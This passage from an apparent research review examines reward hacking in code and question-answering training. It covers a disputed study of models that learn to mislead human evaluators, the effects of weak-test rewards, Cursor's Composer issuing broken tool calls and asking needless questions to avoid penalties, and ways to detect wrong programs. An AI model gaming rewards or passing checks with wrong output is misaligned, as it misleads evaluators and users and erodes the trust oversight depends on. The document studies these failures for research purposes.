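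The calculation covers only the direct effect. A model that learns to write dense code on a third of its training problems may write dense code on all of them, in which case a rise would also appear on problems with complete descriptions.

Wen and colleagues could test the direct effect with their existing verdicts by calculating the false positive rate separately for problems above and below the 384-token limit. The groups would be small, since each model's rate comes from at most 100 or so wrong programs. But if the rate rose clearly among problems that fit within the limit, it would be hard to blame the rise on missing text.

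### The question-answering replication

The critics focused mainly on the other half of the study, where the flaws were more serious. In that half, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code kept only the first 482. Some cutting was unavoidable because the underlying model, Meta's Llama 2, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the code used less than an eighth of that limit.

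Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened story still contained enough information to determine the right answer. By its judgement, 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. A model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed the others would be right only about 56% of the time. (It might do somewhat better if some wrong answers look unlikely even without the story.)

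The reward model scored the arguments without seeing any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When the critics reran the original code, their trained models gave one letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The released initial model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, which required a newer base model, Llama 3.1, that accepts 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

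To find out how much of this came from the story, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the others. They withheld the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the answering model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions.

| | Story | Base model and instructions | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Shortened or missing | Old | Fell slightly |
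| Ablation | Shortened or missing | New | Stayed near chance |
| All changes | Complete | New | Rose from 49% to 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so the story clearly mattered a great deal for accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether it mattered more to the model writing the answers or to the one scoring them. Between the first two rows, the critics changed both the base model and the instructions without testing each change separately. They explain that each long-story run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days and that they could do only one run at a time.

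The ablation also undercuts one of the paper's conclusions. Its summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories, but when those flaws were put back, what the paper calls reward hacking did not return. So the flaws weren't enough to cause it by themselves, and either the older base model or the older instructions must have contributed.

Their definition also matters here because it requires accuracy to fall. In the ablation, the reward rose but accuracy hardly changed, the same pattern Wen and colleagues found in programming. Under the broader definition used earlier, the ablation still shows reward hacking.

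No people judged the answers from these new runs, so the replication can't show whether the corrected model misleads people less. It gives fewer wrong answers, but they might be more persuasive. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the human false positive rate still went from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with this type of reward model. Wrong answers that people approved would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be misled slightly less often, but they would be less likely to recognise any particular wrong answer.

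The replication therefore gives strong reason to distrust the original question-answering results, but much weaker reason to distrust the programming results. The programming set-up had no equivalent of the missing story. The training reward came from running the program, so a correct program that fitted within the limit always earned full marks. The model also received around two-thirds of the descriptions in full. The reward's main weakness was that it used only two easy tests, which the paper acknowledges.

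### Whether the flaws were intended

Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry when RLHF unintentionally leads a model to mislead evaluators. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, which researchers induce on purpose by prompting a model to deceive, fine-tuning it on malicious behaviour or designing a reward to be hacked. They present their experiment as evidence that U-Sophistry emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna and colleagues reply that a set-up with these flaws produces something closer to I-Sophistry.

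In their response, the original authors distinguish the flaws in the reward from the behaviour that followed. They built flawed supervision deliberately, to study its effects. They describe the trained models as model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for systems that researchers create to study a particular problem. Their instructions and fine-tuning data contained no deception, and no reward function explicitly rewarded it. They argue that if a hackable reward were enough to make the result intentional, the same would be true of training on human preferences or on ROUGE.

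They also point out that the programming reward checked two outputs and took no account of how people read code or which tests they would make up, yet evaluators went on to approve more wrong programs. On this view, the researchers introduced the weakness in the reward but not its effect on people.

That is a fair account of the researchers' intentions. But they had modelled the reward on the way people test programs, so it was easy to foresee that it would favour misleading programs, even though they didn't intend it to.

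The authors defend the truncation as realistic, saying that it is common in popular reinforcement learning software and that many others can't afford to train on long texts as the leading AI companies can. They used trlX, whose documentation does describe a component that shortens prompts to a set maximum length. But verl, a newer library, reports an error when a prompt is too long, and the documentation for nano-verl lists shortening as an option that the user has to choose. Developers could easily shorten prompts without noticing, but that doesn't make it good practice to discard the end of a third of the problems.

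Wen and colleagues give a different reason for not showing the reward model the story. They say that people with little time can't check a long article against every answer, and that earlier research on debate between AI models also used judges without access to the full text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators could also read the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

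The critics' main reply is that the paper, which described its method as standard, never mentioned the truncation or the missing story. Their claim about the story is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the story isn't among them. However, the table also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, although that model did receive a shortened version, so a reader could hardly have worked out the actual set-up from it.

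The authors conclude that intentionality is a matter of degree. They still describe the result as unintended, but accept that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere. They also agree that it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect the deception of humans.

The two main charges against the experiment are hard to reconcile. If the truncation was an oversight, its effects were unintended, and the experiment shows what a faulty training run can do without anyone noticing. If it was deliberate, the experiment is closer to I-Sophistry. Either way, the set-up isn't typical of competent RLHF, and that matters more for predicting other models' behaviour than whether the researchers meant to truncate.

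### Which programming claims depend on the set-up

The critique does not undermine the finding about human error. A flaw in training may explain why the programs were misleading, but they still misled the evaluators. The finding is uncertain mainly because the sample was small.

The contrast with the model trained on all the tests also still holds, and it is the best evidence that truncation doesn't explain the whole effect. That model's false positive rate rose much less, and it presumably trained under the same token limits, since Wen and colleagues cite its improvement as evidence that their training code worked. If so, the limits alone don't produce the large effect.

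The limits could still have added to the effect. A dense but wrong program that fits the limit earns no reward when all the tests count, but it can earn the full reward when only two easy tests do. The limits might therefore make code more misleading only in combination with a weak reward, in which case the 18.3-point rise would overstate the effect of the weak reward alone.

The claim about readability is the most open to doubt, because the output limit could explain the denser code even if the reward had no weakness. Wen and colleagues report counts of helper functions and branches only for the initial model and the model trained on two tests. The same counts for the model trained on all the tests would help to identify the cause. If its code had also become denser, the cause would probably be the limits or reinforcement learning in general; if not, the weak reward would be more likely.

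The critique most weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect. The programming result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model, a reward the researchers designed by hand, and limits that cut off many of the problems. A developer who used longer limits and real human judgements might see a smaller or different effect.

Retraining with longer limits would answer much of this. The trained model is public, so other researchers could also collect new verdicts on its programs without retraining. Repeating the original human study would take about 76 hours of evaluators' time, based on the average time per program. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the programming half.

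## Weak tests and human reactions as rewards in other training runs

Wen and colleagues' programming result depends on two claims, and other training runs provide separate evidence on each. The first is that a model rewarded for passing weak tests will write wrong programs that pass them. The second is that a model trained on people's reactions will find ways to get good reactions without doing what those people want. There is more evidence on the first claim, but it is more mixed than the usual warnings about weak tests suggest.

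### A sudden drop in accuracy

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on code. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test within the time limit and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept only problems whose tests covered edge cases and very large inputs. This and other filtering left 8,520 problems.

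To test whether this care was worthwhile, they added problems with weaker tests and trained again. Some of these came from the training set of DeepCoder, another open code model. The researchers had found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's tests for a problem but failed the official ones. Partway through the new run, accuracy suddenly dropped on a separate set of problems with strong tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases, or to write simple programs that are too slow for large inputs.

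If they are right, this is a worse outcome than the one Wen and colleagues found, where correctness stayed level. It would also meet the narrower definitions of reward hacking, which require the true reward to fall. But the researchers only suspect this explanation, and they don't describe checking it against the model's programs. The run also differed in more than the strength of its tests, because the added problems were new and unfiltered. Some could have had tests that reject correct programs. Such tests were a problem in a companion experiment, where the researchers added problems whose official solution failed the tests or whose tests they couldn't verify, and the model stopped improving early.

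A cleaner experiment would keep the problems the same and change only the tests.

### Replacing the tests

Three teams have come closer to that by improving the tests in CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode. All three evaluated the trained models on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of recent competition problems.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, had a language model write two programs for each problem, one to generate test inputs and one to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the original tests and on the new ones, and report using the same problems for both. With the new tests, the share of medium problems solved rose from 78.6% to 81.2%. The gains on easy and hard problems were about one percentage point.

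These gains may come mostly from no longer rejecting correct programs, rather than from catching wrong ones. The original tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least 90% of correct programs, partly because a third of the automatically generated tests broke the problem's rules. If nearly every program fails, correct or not, the model can't learn much from that problem, so repairing the tests would help even if they had never passed a wrong program.

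Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, report a much larger effect. They had GPT-5 write tests, ran them on programs already known to be correct or wrong, and let GPT-5 revise the tests in up to three rounds. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the revised tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 25.05% to 34.57%. The paper's summary reports this 9.52-point gain, which is measured against the same model before reinforcement learning. Training on the original tests raised the score to 27.10%, so the better tests account for at most 7.47 points.

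The paper also reports how well each set of tests sorts people's past submissions:

| Tests used as the reward | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted | LiveCodeBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests | 81.5% | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 86.0% | 85.7% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 89.4% | 83.8% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 89.2% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
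| CodeContests-O | 90.9% | 89.4% | 34.6% |

HardTests, which He and colleagues designed to catch subtle errors, rejects wrong programs almost as often as CodeContests-O does. It also rejects nearly a third of the correct ones, and the model trained on it barely improved. The smallest version of CodeContests+ beats the original tests on both measures, but training on it led to a slightly lower score than training on the originals. So the final score doesn't simply follow the share of wrong programs the tests catch. Some of the differences in score may be due to chance, and some to the problems themselves. Cai and colleagues used identical training settings throughout, but they don't say they matched the problems, and the datasets range from 11,682 to 13,610 problems.

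The third experiment is the best controlled of these. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, asked a language model for wrong programs that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. They then asked for inputs that would break those programs and picked a varied set of tests, which they call RobustTests. Careful problem-setters do something similar when they think of tempting mistakes and write tests to catch them.

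They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 3,300 problems and used roughly 40 tests per problem in every condition, so the number of tests can't explain the outcome. The LiveCodeBench score was 65.41 with tests from CodeContests+ and 68.39 with the full method, which also changed the reward to give a little credit to programs that passed only some of the tests. With the usual all-or-nothing reward, the score was 67.84, so the tests account for about 2.4 points of the 3-point gain. Choosing a more varied set of 40 tests, without writing any new ones, raised the score by 1.5 points.

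That last figure is interesting because evaluators tend to try similar inputs. But the weaker condition here still had 40 tests per problem, more than the APPS average in Wen and colleagues' experiment. All three studies also measure how many problems the trained model solves, but that number can rise or fall without the model's remaining wrong programs becoming harder to catch.

A related paper, *ATGen* (2025), compares code models whose rewards came from different automatic test writers. It reports that the model with the stronger test writer kept improving while the others levelled off. This result is harder to use as evidence because the curves plot the reward itself, and scores on different sets of tests aren't comparable.

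### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, changed only the tests and made them differ much more from each other. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, close to the 2.4 that evaluators wrote in Wen and colleagues' pilot study. Unlike those evaluators, the people who wrote MBPP's tests did so along with the exercises and never saw the programs the tests would judge. Another project has since generated about 105 extra tests per exercise.

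Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the exercises, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward. Everything else was identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random starting points. Before the experiment, Zhang fixed the main analysis and set 1.5 percentage points as the gap that would count as harm.

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failing programs and judged just under half to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests. So roughly 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs.

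This made almost no difference to what the model could do afterwards. On new exercises, the model trained on three tests scored 0.2 points lower than the one trained on a hundred, and Zhang's analysis put the gap at 0.75 points at most. Both scored two to three points higher than the untrained model on new MBPP exercises.

The training algorithm helps to explain this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the runs in this section use, has the model write several programs for the same problem and compares each one with the group:

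advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely. If two programs out of eight pass, each gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If one of the two passing programs is correct and the other is wrong, training reinforces both equally. Training reinforces only wrong code when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program.

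Zhang also found that the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in runs twice as long with two other small models, although one of those experiments could easily have missed a modest rise. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' view that optimisation amplifies what is already there.

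It would be easy to read this as evidence against Wen and colleagues, but the two studies use different denominators. Zhang asks what share of the passing programs are wrong, while the human false positive rate is the share of the wrong programs that pass. The second can rise while the first stays still. In this invented example, 15% of the passing programs are wrong both times:

| Out of 200 programs | Before training | After training |
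|---|---|---|
| Pass the three tests | 100 | 120 |
| Pass but are wrong | 15 | 18 |
| Fail the three tests | 100 | 80 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 15 of 115, or 13% | 18 of 98, or 18% |

Someone who uses the model's output after a quick check is no worse off, because a passing program is as likely to be correct as before. But a larger share of the wrong programs would pass the tests. Part of the rise that Wen and colleagues measured could be harmless in this way, but not all of it, because their model's correctness didn't improve, so an approval became weaker evidence that the output was correct.

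The two training runs also gave the model very different incentives. MBPP exercises are easy enough that most passing programs are correct. APPS problems are harder, and Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two tests that were easiest for the initial model to pass. This difference seems to matter in Zhang's data. Before training, Zhang marked the exercises on which the untrained model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those exercises, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Training only on such exercises might have produced a different result. A larger model or longer training might have too, but Zhang makes no claim about either.

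### Consistent errors and random ones

If 7% of a model's rewards go to wrong programs, the reward may still be good enough, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors. While training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of programs, so that passes became failures. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage of each program is

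(1 − 2p) × its advantage without errors

With p at 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. The trained model's average score was within one point of the error-free run at error rates of up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. (The runs were few, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points.)

Random errors partly cancel out over training, but a missing test lets the same wrong program through every time. Plesner and colleagues say their main experiments don't model repeated errors of this kind.

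*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with planted rules that rewarded wrong answers whenever they had a particular feature. One rule, tied to the word "Certainly", left the model stuck at a mediocre level, while another, tied to the word "python", made its performance collapse. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training was much slower but performance no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost normally.

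These planted rules are cruder than a missing test because a model can add a word to any answer, whereas the input that a test set leaves out differs from problem to problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, describes a more natural case. The automatic check for a set of logic puzzles tested only whether the model had labelled each example correctly. Trained models listed the labels one by one without working out the rule behind them, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

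The results at 80% and 50% suggest that much may depend on which inputs evaluators habitually try. If those inputs varied enough, training might never settle on a particular wrong program. If the inputs were as alike as the tests in Edwards and Shams's study, the error would be close to a rule that always applies. No one appears to have tested this with real evaluators' inputs, but the experiment would take little work because the inputs could come from tests that people have already written.

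### Program repair before language models

Researchers met the same problem years earlier in automatic program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a change to the code (a patch) that makes every test pass. No model is being rewarded, but the search can still find patches that pass every test and are wrong, which is called overfitting. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, cite an earlier study in which 92% to 98% of the patches from three tools were overfitted. Motwani (2021), in *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*, ran four tools on 357 real faults in Java projects and checked the patches with a separate, automatically generated set of tests. Depending on the tool, only 13.8% to 41.6% of the patches passed the whole set, and patches typically broke more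 than they repaired.

Motwani also found that human-written tests usually led to better patches than program-generated ones. This is compatible with the worry about evaluators, because the human-written tests came from the projects' own developers, who knew what the software was for and wrote the tests to keep, with no ten-minute limit. The tests in APPS also come mostly from people with time to prepare, so Motwani's finding has no bearing on how they compare with evaluators' quick ones.

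Motwani's other results suggest that simply asking for more tests would not help much. Larger test sets led to only very slightly better patches, and test sets that covered more of the code were associated with very slightly worse ones.

### Training on what users do

The runs so far all use tests as the reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has trained its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond to its work, and turns those responses into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model and runs its usual evaluations to check that nothing has got much worse. The next version can be ready in about five hours.

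This is a later stage of training; most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says rewards in these sessions depend on whether the code is correct and concise and follows good practice, with extra rewards for qualities such as style and communication. User reactions are useful because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

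Cursor reports two ways its model Composer gained reward without helping anyone. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to issue in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and earns 0, so the broken call is the better choice. On a task with an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, which is better than a broken call. Training would therefore favour broken calls only on the hard tasks, which is where Cursor saw them. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

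The second, less obvious problem was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

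Neither case involves tests that users write. In both, the model gained by leaving nothing to judge, whereas an evaluator checked the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment and passed them. Both faults were in Cursor's rules for turning reactions into rewards, and a user who asked for an edit and got a needless question wasn't fooled. These examples show that training on real users can go wrong without users approving bad code.

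### Are users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when training on real use, but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

This has some merit. Users know their own project, can run new code alongside the rest of it, and suffer if it breaks, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators were given an isolated puzzle and had no use for the answer.

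But users can only report problems they notice in time. Cursor says it typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a fault affects one use in a thousand. If the code runs 20 times in the first hour, there is a 98% chance that the fault doesn't appear and the edit is rewarded. After 5,000 runs the fault will almost certainly have appeared, but by then Cursor may have released many new versions of the model. The company expects feedback to become rarer and more informative as its models take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. That would help with faults that appear when someone first uses the finished work, but much less with rare ones.

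The gains Cursor measured have the same limitation. In a comparison with real users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. These are probably real improvements, since people tend to remove code that doesn't work. But incorrect code also stays in place and draws no complaints if nobody notices the error. If training had made Composer's mistakes harder to notice, the first two figures would have improved too. To distinguish these explanations, Cursor would need to check whether a sample of the edits users kept were correct.

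Program repair offers some evidence of how well skilled people make this kind of judgement. Researchers who build repair tools usually judge the correctness of each patch themselves, by comparing it with a human developer's fix. Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches from 14 tools and tested them automatically against the developers' fixes. The tests showed that 10 of the 257 patches the original researchers had called correct were wrong. However, the tests caught only 72% of the patches the researchers had called wrong. If they missed a similar share of the wrong patches among the 257, the true number would be about 14.

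An error rate of around 5% is far lower than the 30% to 48% of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of approved patches and the second is a share of wrong programs. The researchers also had a correct answer in front of them and no ten-minute limit, but many were judging their own tools and had a reason to be generous.

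Even with these advantages, they could disagree. Three tools produced the same patch for one fault in a charting library. One team called it correct, another called it overfitting, and the third couldn't decide. Independent experts said it was overfitting. Ye and colleagues then discussed it by email with the researchers who built two of the tools, who eventually agreed it was correct.

### Putting people's tests back in

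These runs make it more plausible that a weak reward can hold a model back, and they show that the damage varies greatly with the problems and the pattern of errors. They don't measure how the resulting programs would do when a person makes up a few tests for them. The experiments with weak tests score programs on fixed sets, and Cursor records reactions without checking whether the code is right.

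Zhang's experiment would be a good place to add the missing step because researchers wouldn't need to train another model. The public training logs include programs from the beginning and end of each run. Researchers could give evaluators wrong programs from both stages in random order and count how many pass the tests that the evaluators write. They could do the same for the model trained on a hundred tests per exercise. If wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests more often after training on three tests than after training on a hundred, that would support Wen and colleagues' finding with a different model and set of problems, and without the disputed token limits.

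## Ways to catch a wrong program that passes the evaluator's tests

When a program passes all of an evaluator's tests, adding another test of the same kind usually helps little. The evaluator needs an input they haven't thought of, and a computer can often find one by comparing several programs written for the same problem.

### Inputs on which programs disagree

Suppose an evaluator has two programs for the cinema ticket problem and doesn't know which is right. One, invented for this example, gives change for a 100 as three 25s when it can, even if it has a 50. The other gives a 50 and a 25 when it can. A computer can run both on all 3,279 possible queues of one to seven customers, and their answers differ on only four. The evaluator works through one of those four by hand, such as 25 25 25 25 50 100 50, and finds that everyone can get change, so the program that prints NO is wrong.

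Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a system on this principle. It scores each possible input by how much the person's answer should reduce the uncertainty about which program is right:

information gain = uncertainty before the answer − average uncertainty after it

If two programs are equally likely to be the right one, there is one bit of uncertainty about which to choose. Testing another typical queue gives no information, because both programs print the same answer and the odds stay at 50:50. The queue above gives a full bit if the evaluator never makes mistakes. If the evaluator is right 85% of the time, one answer gives about 0.4 bits, and two independent answers that agree have a 97% chance of identifying the right program.

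Zhong and colleagues tested the system on SQL, a language for querying databases. One request asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong program listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. This program wrongly returns "Alice" if Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat. Few people would notice the error in the code, but anyone looking at a database with just those two students can see that the answer shouldn't include Alice.

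For each request, a language model wrote many candidate programs, and the system kept the 16 most common kinds. It then searched for a small database on which the most likely candidates gave different outputs. Eleven university students with no experience of SQL chose the output they thought was correct for 240 requests, using databases with about eight records on average. Because people make mistakes, the system lowered a program's probability after an unfavourable answer instead of discarding it. The program it finally chose was correct for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for the model's own first choice. Database experts had also scored 75% when they wrote programs for these requests.

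In a simulation with a perfect annotator, up to three small, chosen databases, with ten records in total, led to the right program 91% of the time. The ordinary sample databases supplied with the requests, which averaged 33,295 records, did so 86% of the time, and a single small, chosen database did so 81% of the time. A large ordinary input can therefore beat one small, well-chosen one, but no person could work out the answer from that many records.

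The method fails if no candidate is right, as happened for 12% of the requests in the human study. It also finds nothing if all the candidates share the same mistake. This could be a serious problem for a model trained on weak tests, because training may have made most of its programs wrong in the same way. For example, coin programs that all take the largest coin first will give the same output for every input. Drawing candidates from several models should help, provided they don't all make that mistake. The method also compares only outputs, so it can't identify a program that is correct but too slow.

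### Inputs aimed at one program

The competition website Codeforces lets contestants "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated this with a language model. The model examines the program, runs small experiments on it and calculates, for example, whether a number could grow too large for the computer to store. It then writes code that generates an input meant to break the program. If the attempt doesn't work, the model can use the result to try again.

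Shi and colleagues tried this on wrong programs that had passed a weaker set of tests, so they resemble the programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of them, but only 23.8% without step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-5-Mini, the full system broke 51.4%. Removing the component that analyses the program lowered this only to 49.9%, so that component added less than one might expect in a system designed to target individual programs.

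If half of the programs that pass an evaluator's tests are wrong, and an attack breaks 64.8% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, 26% of the surviving programs are still wrong. This is a large improvement on 50%, but surviving an attack is weak evidence that a program is correct unless the attacker usually breaks wrong programs.

The researchers also added the new inputs to the tests in CodeContests+. On problems with a single correct output, the tests then rejected 96.3% of wrong programs, up from 85.7%. The system seems to have aimed many of the inputs at programs from the same collection, so the improvement on new programs may be smaller.

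This system would be hard to use on a new problem because it needs a trusted solution to supply the correct output for each input. Without one, an evaluator might have an input with 100,000 customers and no idea what the answer should be. Comparing candidate programs avoids this difficulty by keeping the inputs small enough for a person to work out the correct output.

### Tests that are themselves wrong

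Generated tests can also contain mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined tasks that reward an AI agent if its patch for a reported bug in real software passes the tests. Rajan collected wrong patches that passed, then had a language model write extra tests to reject them. A useful test must fail on the wrong patch and pass on the reference fix written by the software's developers.

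Of the 105 new tests that clearly passed or failed on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others expected the opposite of the documented behavior. A model trained with such tests would lose reward for correct code.

An AI judge assessed whether each test would block the corresponding wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in the other 16 it passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. In the run that didn't first check tests against the reference fix, the judge reported that 7 of 8 weak tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

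Running each new test on both patches catches these mistakes with little effort. In a later part of the audit, Rajan used this approach on 324 patches that AI reviewers had judged wrong, all from the data used to train a public coding agent. It produced a working test for 290 of them. These patches had passed their original tests, one by recognising the random seeds in the tests and returning stored answers.

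The supposedly wrong programs need checking too. When Rajan asked a model for wrong patches without showing it the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the reference fix. Counting all 91 as successful hacks would have meant blaming the tests for accepting correct code. Running the code also can't show what the task required. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the written description more closely than the reference fix did.

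### People checking generated checks

If there is no reference solution, a person could review the check itself. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a statement in code that should be true whenever the program runs correctly. Unlike unit tests, the assertions in this study applied to any valid input and described what the output should look like. Each participant saw a function, a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

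The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. If half of a set of assertions are correct, a programmer's approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to only 59%.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list, so it rejected correct output for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake. All of the incorrect assertions in this experiment could reject correct output, so approving them would mainly cause false alarms. An assertion can also be too weak to catch a wrong program. Participants rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour, but they were only slightly able to tell which assertions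 were weak. For correct assertions, their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect.

Explanations written by a language model didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

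These results suggest asking people about specific outputs when possible. The students in Zhong and colleagues' study chose the right output 72% of the time, usually from more than two options, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Working out whether one small queue can get change is also a smaller task than deciding whether a general statement holds for every queue.

### AI reviewers

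An AI reviewer can read code and, if it has the tools, run its own tests. OpenAI published work in 2024 on AI critics that help people find bugs, and Wen and colleagues cite that work as one possible aid for evaluators.

In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches to review for Django, a widely used web framework. All had passed the benchmark's standard tests. After checking the labels, the researchers counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based mainly on a stronger set of tests. The models could read the code and run commands but couldn't see either set of tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

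| Model | Effort | Wrong patches not accepted | Correct patches not accepted (false alarms) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
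| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

(A few reviews by Sonnet and Haiku contained no usable verdict, and the table counts these as refusals to accept.)

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved a similar share of the trained model's wrong programs, 47.9%, but the tasks and the ways of choosing programs differed too much to conclude that people and AI reviewers are equally good. Shen and colleagues estimate that if one in six incoming patches is wrong, using Opus at high effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

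The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. For six patches it clearly did, and at high effort Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of these six, while Haiku accepted two. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and an AI model classified the patches without a person checking the results.

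Across all three models, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of those mentioned the defect that made it count as wrong. A developer who read the comments as well as the verdict might therefore catch more errors. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses this kind of review, though their results are not favorable to it.

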